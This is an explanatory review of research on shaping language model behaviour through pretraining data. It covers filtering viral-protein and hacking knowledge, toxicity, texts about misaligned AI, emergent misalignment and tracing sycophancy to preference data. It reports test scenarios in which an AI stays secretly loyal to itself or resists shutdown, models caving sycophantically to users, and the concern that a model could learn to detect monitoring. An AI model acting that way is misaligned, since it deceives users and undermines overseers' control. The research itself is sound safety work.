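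Two million tokens is still only about 15 novels' worth of text, far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. A model can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without necessarily getting better at answering difficult questions. On medical questions, the DETER model stayed behind the document-filtered model throughout the longest fine-tuning runs, but it had caught up with the token-filtered model by the end. The method seems to delay relearning considerably without preventing it.

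### Protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which researchers can write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in missing letters and can help predict what a change to the protein will do. Such models are useful in medicine but could also help someone design a dangerous virus, so some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well this filtering works on models with 8 million to 3 billion weights.

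The filter mainly affected performance on viral proteins. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8 percent of the entries) from the training data raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161 in a model with 650 million weights and changed the loss on other proteins by no more than 0.006. The filtered model with 3 billion weights was also clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, though most of that decline came from a single family of viruses.

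Filtering only partly removed the models' ability to model viral proteins, because some of what a model learns from other proteins also applies to viruses. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, they became better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models made 99 percent of that improvement on non-viral proteins and 36 percent on viral ones. Much less transferred between families of viruses, so removing some families from the training data mostly left a model's performance on the others unchanged.

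Fine-tuning the filtered models restored their performance on viral proteins to nearly the level of the unfiltered models, at a computing cost of $47 to $79 in the most expensive case. The data for most of these proteins are public, so the scarcity that O'Brien and colleagues count on would offer little protection. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. They add that their tests measure predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and nobody yet knows how closely the two are related.

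Restoring the ability took more compute in larger models, both because they need more compute per token and because they had more to recover and so needed more tokens. But Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their original training data to recover. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with document filtering, even the absolute number of tokens fell slightly with size. It is therefore unclear whether the protection would be stronger or weaker in a model hundreds of times larger.

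### Facts and skills

The largest model in this group of cases is Kimi K3.1 Pro, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to publish the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 81 percent for the released version and 33.3 percent for the previous model, K3.

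The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But about five sixths of the improvement over K3 happened without the cyberattack material. Ordinary programming practice could account for much of this, since exploiting a flaw and repairing one both require reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does and testing ideas until one works. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as offensive and defensive hacking.

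Filtering can remove an arbitrary fact more easily than a skill. A model can't work out from general chemistry which year a laboratory published a method, so it has to guess if it never reads the date. If only a few hundred documents contain the date, a filter with high recall can remove nearly every chance to learn it. A model learns a skill from millions of documents about other things, each of which contributes a little, and those documents remain in G after the filter deletes the ones that apply the skill to a harmful purpose.

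The evidence fits this distinction fairly well. The *Deep Ignorance* models fell to about chance when they had to produce specific facts without seeing any options. The protein models, which can apply general patterns to viruses, kept part of their ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose task depends most on general skill, kept nearly all of its ability. Rathi and Radford showed that a filter can also remove a broad ability, at least in small models, but they did this by excluding all of medicine and not only its harmful uses. Excluding all of programming would presumably stop a model from hacking, but few people would want a model that can't program.

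Kimi is a weak test of pretraining filters, however. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training after pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning on practical tasks, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, also notes that the two models share the same base. Unless K3's pretraining data had already gone through the filter, the base was trained on text about cyberattacks before any was removed, and the later training could draw on that knowledge. The small drop might then be due as much to the filter being applied late as to the nature of hacking.

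The distinction between facts and skills may also change as models improve. A small model has to read a fact to know it, but a more capable one might work it out from related facts that the filter kept. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering might become more effective with model size up to a point, then less effective as models learn more from the few examples the filter misses. None of the pretraining experiments can settle this, because the largest model in them has 6.9 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

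## Filtering toxic text and writing about AI

Toxicity, the tendency to write insults, slurs or threats, is a propensity rather than a piece of knowledge. A model can't recite the details of a virus it has never read about, but it can insult someone using only ordinary words, which also appear in novels, court reports and history books.

Filtering toxic text out of the training data reduces toxicity in ordinary use but does not eliminate it. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues trained a model with 160 million weights and sampled 25 continuations of each test prompt. Filtering lowered the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 56 percent to 30 percent. Some researchers have also found that a cleaner corpus makes the remaining toxicity harder to train away.

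### Adding toxic text to a clean corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to a filtered collection of web pages. They raised the forum's share from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five points and kept the amount of clean text the same, so the corpus grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. For each blend, they trained two models with a billion weights each, using different random seeds.

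They expected toxic data to reduce entanglement. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts must share directions in its activations, and pushing the activations along one direction disturbs the others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. The measure is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with another or is its exact opposite.

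They computed this only for a toy network, which had to fit 12 features from three simple random processes into four dimensions. Even the best possible arrangement has an average entanglement of 0.43, and the trained networks had about 0.8. When one process supplied little of the data, its features were more entangled than the rest, but the gap closed as its share grew.

The evidence for the billion-weight models is less direct. The team trained linear classifiers to recognize toxic statements from the activations of each attention head, a small unit within a layer. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25 percent forum posts, and more heads reached high accuracy. Toxicity was therefore easier to detect in that model's activations, but its direction may still have been mixed with other concepts.

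They then steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity during generation. The toxicity scores below, measured on two sets of prompts, range from 0 to 100. A higher loss means worse predictions of ordinary web text.

| Training data | Steering | Toxigen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
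| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% forum posts | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% forum posts | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% forum posts | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the forum posts made the model more toxic. With weak steering, it did at least as well as the clean model did with medium steering, and its predictions degraded less. Beyond 10 percent forum posts, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean one.

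The advantage is less general than the title suggests. At a loss of about 2.85, the model trained on forum posts was far less toxic on one set of prompts and slightly more toxic on the other. Medium steering raised its loss by 0.23, compared with 0.12 for the clean model. Lower entanglement should have had the opposite effect, so the same setting may have steered this model more strongly.

Preference training gives better support for the idea, because it doesn't depend on finding a direction. After direct preference optimization, the clean model scored 38.9 and 29.7 for toxicity on the two sets, while the model with 10 percent forum posts scored 27.5 and 13.0 at almost the same loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers produced only small differences. In mixture terms, raising α from almost zero to about 0.1 led to a less toxic model after this optimization. A larger H seems to have given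 the later training a clearer example of what to suppress.

### Training only on safe text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, studied how the choice of pretraining data affects compliance with harmful requests. They scored web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections. Every model then received the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusing, and afterwards refused nearly every harmful request. The models differed only after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, so the experiment mainly tests how well refusals survive further training.

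| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of pages scored 1–3 | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on pages scored 4–5 | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons | 20.0% |

The last three rows are cumulative. The rewriting kept each page's facts but changed how it presented them. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

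Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has seen no unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. But the harmless pages were also a narrower selection that covered fewer facts, which might account for a five-point difference. The improvement from the rewritten pages is more informative. A rewritten page belongs to neither H nor G, since it has the subject matter of one and the attitude of the other, so subtraction could not have produced it.

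The order of the data can matter too. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same sources and interventions but started the interventions after 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20 or 60 percent often gave the most robust models, especially after harmless fine-tuning. Starting from the beginning worked better when the team steered models towards safe text during generation, and it also made safe and harmful examples easier to separate in the activations. The mixture formula can't represent these effects, because α, H and G don't depend on the order of the documents.

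### Knowledge and propensities

These results seem to conflict with the success of the biology filters. O'Brien and colleagues explain this by distinguishing precise knowledge, which filtering can remove, from propensities such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, for which a model may benefit from having seen bad behaviour. When they attacked several of the safety-pretrained models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and examples in the prompt could still bring out harmful behaviour.

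They offer this as speculation, and the experiments differ in what they measure as well as in the kind of content. The biology tests measure whether a model can answer, while the safety tests measure whether it will try. A model that knows no virology but agrees to help a poisoner would therefore look safe on the biology tests but not on the safety tests.

Rathi and Radford examined both questions in the same models. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models, some of which had lost most of their medical knowledge to filtering, to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The loss-masked model, which had read the medical tokens but had not been trained to predict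 them, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

They attribute this to how easily a model can recognize an unfamiliar subject. A model that has never trained on medical words can learn to refuse whenever such words appear. Toxic text uses familiar words in unfamiliar ways, so a model trained on clean data gets no such signal. In another test, classifiers trained on the filtered models' activations could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as those trained on the unfiltered model's activations, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical requests, but would find it hard to allow one branch of medicine and forbid another.

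This fits the distinction between knowledge and propensities, with one exception. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. It had also lost medical knowledge, so losing knowledge does not by itself make refusals easy to control. Perhaps the medical passages that a document filter misses made familiar and unfamiliar words harder to tell apart. The ordinary requests were general instructions, so the test doesn't show whether refusals would spread to a neighbouring subject such as biology.

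### What models read about AI

A story about a computer that deceives its owners may affect a chatbot differently from a human reader, because developers tell the chatbot that it is an AI and the story suggests how an AI behaves. If a model's persona is drawn from its training text, stories about AI could strongly influence that persona. Researchers call the harmful version of this effect self-fulfilling misalignment.

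Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested it by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text. The four main versions differed in what they read about AI:

- The unfiltered model read the ordinary corpus.
- The filtered model read a corpus from which a list of terms had removed most writing about AI. The list flagged 9.3 percent of the documents in the first stage and 7.9 percent in the second, and repeated text from the rest of the corpus took their place.
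- The misalignment-upsampled model read the ordinary corpus plus 5.5 billion tokens about AI systems that behave badly.
- The alignment-upsampled model read the ordinary corpus plus 5.5 billion tokens about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations.

The filter was deliberately broad. It removed any document that named an AI company or a fictional machine such as HAL 9000, or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". It even caught a podcast transcript in which a guest imagined a war between humans and another intelligent species.

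Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the new system loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. A language model wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts. For each of these, the team generated training documents about similar situations, roughly 2,800 for each kind of behaviour, including news stories, research papers and science fiction. The other 1,503 questions came from textbook chapters and had no matching documents.

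The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column shows results on the article-based questions after further training on conversations and preferences, with no added description of the assistant. Some other models received only half a billion tokens of the artificial documents, either during the 50-billion-token stage or in an extra billion tokens at the end.

| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions | After later training |
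|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned AI added in the second stage | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Misaligned AI added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Aligned AI added in the second stage | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Aligned AI added at the very end | 1% | 1% | 15% |
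| Filtered, aligned AI added throughout | 4% | 4% | 16% |

Removing nearly all writing about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions by 14 percentage points. Adding good examples without removing anything lowered it by 36 points. Doing both lowered it slightly more in the base model, but this extra gain disappeared after later training.

When Tice and colleagues spread examples throughout pretraining, bad ones had much less effect than good ones. But a tenth as many bad examples, placed late, raised the rate by 22 to 29 points, and much of that increase survived later training. Surprisingly, the model that read about misaligned AI throughout pretraining ended up better than the unfiltered one after later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target, as in the experiments with 4chan. They cannot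 clearly explain the effects of timing, and they had the resources for only one training run per condition.

Training on good examples somewhat lowered scores on tests of general ability. Across seven such tests, the average score after later training fell from 49 percent to 45 percent for the model trained on good examples throughout, and to 47 percent for the models trained on them late. On a test of physical common sense, the score of the model trained on them throughout fell from 66 to 55 percent. Filtering alone lowered the average score by one point.

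The improvement lasted through further fine-tuning on some 730 million tokens of harmless conversations. However, it did not protect the models from emergent misalignment.

It is also unclear how much the models learned beyond this kind of test. The textbook questions had no matching documents, but they covered similar dilemmas in the same format. When the team instead added classic novels rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI companion, misaligned choices fell much less. The added documents also had little effect on broad personality traits such as extraversion. Choosing between two written options is very different from acting well over a long task, and models of this size are too weak to be tested realistically on long tasks.

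### Why adding did more than removing

Filtering out dangerous knowledge has worked if the model has no answer when someone asks how to make a virus more infectious. Filtering out text about AI is different, because a model that is told it will be shut down still has to respond somehow. If it has read nothing about AI in that position, it must rely on text about people, companies and animals, which often resist threats to their existence. The filtered model's 31 percent may come from such text. Even a perfect subtraction yields only G, which may not contain the behaviour that a developer wants.

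The mixture formula helps explain how so few documents could have such a large effect. If A is the distribution of the new documents about aligned AI, the new corpus is roughly 0.99P + 0.01A, so α falls by only one percent of its value. But a prompt about an AI facing a moral dilemma is far more probable under A than under P. If it is 400 times more probable, conditioning on the prompt raises A's weight from 1 to 80 percent. If the old text leads to a misaligned choice 45 percent of the time and A never does, the combined rate is 0.2 × 45, or 9 percent, which is what the team observed.

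I chose the ratio of 400 to fit that result, so the match is no evidence for the account. A better check is to apply the same ratio to the bad examples. If these always lead to misaligned choices, the rate should rise to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 45, or 89 percent. It rose to 51 percent when the bad examples were spread throughout pretraining, and to 74 percent at most when they came late. So the networks were not simply averaging their sources, and the formula alone doesn't explain why good examples had more effect than bad ones.

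 The added text also leaves the old text in place, so a suitable prompt could still bring the old behaviour back.

The comparison between adding and removing documents was also unfair, because the filter deleted neutral and favourable writing about AI along with the bad, while the new documents were dense and addressed the same dilemmas as the test. A filter that removed only depictions of misbehaviour might do better. Tice and colleagues still see a use for selective filtering. For instance, it could remove detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect when it is being monitored.

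### Keeping the text and changing its role

If a model benefits from seeing bad text, a developer can keep the text and change what the model learns from it. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues did this with small models by putting one marker before each training sentence that an automatic scorer rated as acceptable and another before the rest. The models learned to predict both kinds of sentence, and the developer supplied the marker for acceptable text when using them. This method, called conditional training, reduced the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Using it throughout pretraining worked better than introducing it for the last tenth of pretraining.

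Conditional training gives the network the labels that the mixture formula needs. The network learns something close to G after one marker and something close to H after the other. But H remains intact, and the models tended to write toxic text after the marker for bad sentences. Deleting that marker before release would make H harder to reach but would not remove it.

Maini and colleagues extended the idea by inserting a warning tag at random points in harmful passages and using it to steer the model during generation. At each step, the program checks how likely the tag is to follow each candidate continuation and discards the half with the highest probabilities. Combined with the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, this lowered the success rate of harmful requests to 8.4 percent after the mathematics fine-tuning. The rate was about 30 percent for a model that wasn't trained on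 the tag until instruction tuning.

A model can also be trained to understand bad text without learning to write it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) kept training a billion-weight model on a blend that included 212 million tokens from toxic Reddit threads. One version used loss masking on the toxic words, and the other used an "unlikelihood" loss, which penalizes the model for giving those words a high probability. Both versions represented the difference between toxic and civil comments better than an ordinarily trained model, and both wrote less toxic text. Training on only the harmless sentences from the same threads did not improve how well the model represented that difference. The unlikelihood version was somewhat worse than the masked one at predicting harmless Reddit posts, which suggests that the penalty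 also affected the forum's general style.

Loss masking is also one of the methods that Rathi and Radford used to make models ignorant of medicine. Its effect depends on which words the developer masks. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues masked only the names in biographies of invented authors. This cut the share of answers that gave a name from 34 percent under ordinary training to 4 percent, but the share of questions answered fully correctly fell only from 28 percent to 21 percent. The model had still trained on the facts and lost only the habit of stating the name. The method therefore suits unwanted ways of speaking better than unwanted facts, unless the developer masks the facts too. Wang and colleagues leave resistance to adversarial prompts for future work, so it is unknown how completely the method removes what it targets.

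Coalson and colleagues went further and trained the model against the text that promotes toxicity. They began with influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more. Deleting the most influential examples, up to a tenth of the data, reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half the data reduced it by 33 percent but made the model much worse at predicting text. Many of the examples ranked highly because of common words unrelated to toxicity.

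They therefore scored single tokens, subtracted each token's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text, and selected 2 percent of all tokens, including the immediate neighbours of the worst ones. The model then trained to minimize

L = −Σ log p(other tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens),

with λ set to 1. The first sum rewards good predictions of ordinary text, and the second penalizes the model for making the selected tokens probable. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell to 5.4 percent, compared with 30 percent for filtering and 33 percent for preference training. The cost was small: accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 45.0 to 43.3 percent.

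An analysis of the activations found no clear direction for toxicity in the models trained this way. Preference training still lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation further, from 5.4 to 3.5 percent. That is a larger effect than would be expected if, as Li and colleagues argue, later training needs a clear representation of toxicity to work on.

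## Sycophancy and the search for the data that causes it

Flattery reads much like sincere praise, so a developer can't find the source of sycophancy by judging the tone of documents. Data attribution lets the developer look for H by estimating which training examples change the model's behaviour, whatever they seem to be about. If a small set turned out to cause the flattery, the developer could delete it and train again.

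### Scoring one example

The effect of one training example is the difference in behaviour between a model trained with it and one trained without it. Measuring this for every example in a dataset of 260,000 would take 260,001 training runs, so researchers estimate the effects from a single trained model. They usually use influence functions, which Coalson and colleagues used to find toxic tokens.

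Let θ be the network's weights, L(z, θ) its loss on example z, and φ(θ) a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a flattering answer. Now let z count slightly more in training, with an extra weight of ε. Its gradient, ∇L, pulls the weights towards values that fit z better, and the other examples resist. How far the weights move depends on the curvature of the total loss, a matrix written C here. They move a long way in directions where the loss is flat and hardly at all where it is steep. The weights settle at a point that differs from the old one by −εC⁻¹∇L(z, θ). Multiplying by the gradient of φ gives the change in behaviour per unit of extra weight:

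I(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ C⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Deleting one of n examples means setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted effect of the deletion is −I(z)/n.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point, but language models are not trained that way. C is also too large to compute. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it layer by layer or leave it out.

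The choice of φ also affects which training examples rank highest. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Influence* that if φ is the probability of one particular answer, the top-ranked examples tend to resemble that answer's wording. They asked a misaligned model about revenge, and its answer happened to mention identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training examples about legal terms and tax relief. When they instead let φ measure the activations along a concept vector v, a direction that represents a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy, the top-ranked themes included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

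They also derive cheaper scores that need no gradients. Suppose the training data answer a prompt x with y, and the untrained model would have answered y′. The projection difference is

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where a stands for the activations. It is large when the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer would have. An even simpler score, the vector filter, leaves out y′. For 1,000 examples, influence functions took 1,161 seconds, the projection difference 142 and the vector filter 57.

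These scores do not all measure the same thing. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods based on gradients ranked the training data quite differently from methods based on activations or shared wording, so the "most influential" examples depend partly on the method.

An attribution score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the behavior being traced. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted habit of answering one nonsense word with another, then tried to identify the training steps responsible. Ranking the steps by gradient size, which doesn't take the habit into account, matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs. The most convincing check is still to retrain without the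 top-ranked examples.

### Adding up the scores

To find the effect of deleting a whole group S, the standard method adds the scores of its members:

I(S) = Σ I(z), over all z in S.

This is the mixture view applied to single examples. If the model's distribution were exactly P = ΣwᵢPᵢ, its average score for a behaviour, B, would be the weighted average of the documents' scores, Bᵢ. Deleting a group with a total share of w would then change B by

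Σ wᵢ(B − Bᵢ)/(1 − w),

summed over the group. Each document contributes its own term, whatever else is in the group, and only the rescaling by 1 − w depends on the whole. Suppose two of ten equally long documents flatter the reader and the other eight don't. A program that copies frequencies will flatter 20 percent of the time. Each flattering document contributes 0.1 × (0.2 − 1), or −0.08. The two together contribute −0.16, and dividing by 0.8 gives −0.2, which takes the rate to exactly zero. For such a program, a developer could rank the documents and delete from the top.

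In a network that generalizes, the effect of deleting two documents need not equal the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. If both documents give the date of a discovery, deleting either one may change nothing, while deleting both removes the fact. The separate effects then add up to zero, although the joint effect is large. If instead each document contains half of a procedure, deleting either one removes the ability to carry it out, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect.

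Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, stress that the additive rule comes from the straight-line approximation in the formula and is not a property of retraining. They keep the next term of the expansion, which adds

(1/2n²) Σ uₐᵀKu_b, over all pairs a and b in the group.

Here u is the shift in the weights that the formula gives for each example, up to the factor 1/n, and K is the curvature of φ. When K is positive in every direction, the term for a pair is positive if the two examples affect the behaviour in similar ways and negative if they affect it in opposing ways. On six combinations of datasets and small models, this correction brought the predictions much closer to the results of retraining.

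Heo and colleagues also used it to choose fine-tuning data for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. It gave the best results on five of seven tasks, while choosing by the standard scores did worse than choosing at random. The top-ranked examples resembled each other, so each added little to the rest. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek describe the same weakness in what they call the rank-and-pick rule (*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, 2026). Finding the most influential group of a given size would mean comparing every possible group, which is impossible for any realistic dataset.

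### When a few hundred examples are enough

Attribution has worked best on emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on narrow, harmful data causes broad misbehaviour. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets: biased opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and faulty arithmetic. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed some from the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained the models.

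Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the model's score for "evil". Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make the model considerably more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, the full dataset gave a score of about 1 out of 100, and the selected subset gave about ten times that. Some of this increase is expected, because a good ranking leaves out most of the harmless half of the data and so raises the share of harmful examples.

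The method was also selective on real data. Kowal and colleagues trained a base model on a public collection of human-written conversations, 2 to 3 percent of them toxic. Training raised the model's score for following instructions over several turns from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent of the data that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

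Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used datasets in which every example is bad, which removed the complication of the harmless half. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice and repeated each filtering experiment with 12 random seeds. The fully trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 45 percent of the time.

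| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| Without a random 20% | about 45% |
| Without the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Without the least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The influence ranking clearly predicted how the data affected sycophancy. Training on the most influential tenth of the data gave a sycophancy rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. The rate fell fairly steadily in between, so the examples do not divide neatly into a few that cause sycophancy and many that are harmless.

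Yet deleting the worst fifth of the data lowered the rate by only five points, because the remaining data was redundant with it. A random 5 percent of the examples, about 300, produced the full effect. If the effects of separate groups added up, 20 such groups would give a misalignment rate of about 900 percent, which is impossible. A small share of the data is therefore enough to cause the behaviour but not necessary for it, and a developer trying to remove the behaviour needs to find examples that are necessary.

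The scores also depended on the model being trained. For two of the three kinds of advice, rankings from different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while separate runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. This dependence fits poorly with the mixture view, in which a document belongs to H or G regardless of which model is trained on it. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but these qualities explained only part of the ranking. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect interactions between kinds of examples.

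Even text that strongly activates the right concept may not cause the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the persona features they had linked to misalignment. They selected 1,000 documents for each of three features and turned them into training conversations, preserving the human authors' content and tone. Of the models trained on these conversations, the most misaligned gave misaligned answers 4.6 percent of the time, and 32 percent of its answers were incoherent.

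Vetter and colleagues then had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these raised the misalignment rate to as much as 10.8 percent, with only 5 percent of the answers incoherent. For the largest model, synthetic answers based on the selected documents gave a rate of 10.4 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for those based on random documents, so the content still mattered. They suggest that the synthetic answers may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, which a web page about a villain does not do. The experiment can't show what such pages contribute during pretraining, when the model has no assistant role yet.

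### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The search for the source of sycophancy had a less encouraging result. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often models give up a correct answer when the user objects. They used 1,000 exam questions that all their models answered correctly and challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The sycophancy rate is the share of challenges after which the model switched to a wrong answer.

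For OLMo 3 with 7 billion weights, the sycophancy rate was 12 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, rose to 32 percent after preference training, and stayed about the same after later reinforcement learning. Preference training used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. The dataset had 260,000 pairs. In about half, the large model Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and the tiny Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models.

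Blank and colleagues looked for sycophancy in these pairs and found almost none. Only 4 percent of the examples had more than one turn, which this kind of sycophancy requires. The user corrected a fact in 11 examples, and the assistant did not abandon a right answer in any of them. A language model that judged every pair found agreement with the user's views in 5.9 percent of preferred answers and 6.4 percent of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the preferred answer just 10.6 percent of the time. Someone who read this data would expect training on it to make a model less sycophantic.

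The cause was the difference between the two writers. Qwen3 32B is about 22 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B, and the student learned to be more like the one and less like the other, even in situations that the data did not contain. The training objective helps explain this. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

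ln[p_C(y)/p_R(y)],

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the preferred and rejected writers give to an answer y. A mixture adds distributions, whereas this objective learns from their ratio. Across 15 pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio of their sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates.

Training on the half written by the two Qwen models gave a sycophancy rate of 35 percent in the main analysis and 38.1 percent in the detailed results. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the student learned to prefer the tiny model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. The table shows some of the pairs, with each writer's own sycophancy rate in brackets.

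| Preferred writer | Rejected writer | Student's sycophancy | Sycophancy when the user names a wrong answer | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.5% | 97.5% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% | 98.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 15.8% | 98.1% | 56.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% | 96.8% | 57.6% |
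| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.6% | 81.7% | 39.3% |

Reversing the labels is a poor remedy, because the student also learns to answer like a much weaker model. Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the 21 percent of answers that had no readable choice. The pair of OLMo 2 models is more promising. The preferred writer caved more than a quarter of the time, but the rejected writer caved more often, and the student became no more sycophantic than before. Its exam accuracy matched that of the most sycophantic student, though exam accuracy is a weak measure of how helpful its ordinary answers are.

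### Why deleting 60,000 examples did nothing

Blank and colleagues also tried to find and remove the responsible examples using probe-based data attribution. This method measures how preference training changed the model's activations on the test questions, then looks for pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers differ in the same direction. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked examples had reduced another unwanted behaviour, in which a model complies because of a distracting addition to the prompt, by 63 percent. Removing up to 60,000 examples, nearly a quarter of the dataset, did not reduce the rate of sycophancy.

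Their experiments with random subsets help explain the failure. Training on 10,000 of the pairs written by the two Qwen models gave a rate of 14.3 percent, 50,000 gave 27.3 percent, and 75,000 gave 31.1 percent, about the same as the whole dataset. Even if all 60,000 deleted examples had come from these pairs, about 65,000 would have remained, enough to produce a rate of roughly 30 percent. To lower the rate much further, the filter would have had to find examples that contributed much more than average, and there were apparently few of them.

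Searching for the opposite effect gave a similar result. Logit-linear selection ranked the pairs by how strongly a system prompt describing sycophancy shifted a model towards the preferred answer. Training on the top 25,000 pairs made the model no more sycophantic than training on a random 25,000. With other training settings, the top pairs made it up to 3 points more sycophantic than the random ones. On an older preference dataset, the same technique did find a more sycophantic subset.

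The data that causes sycophancy is therefore not always spread so thinly. Kowal and colleagues also reduced sycophancy by filtering datasets in which half of the examples were deliberately bad. Whether a developer can isolate the cause seems to depend on both the trait and how the data was produced.

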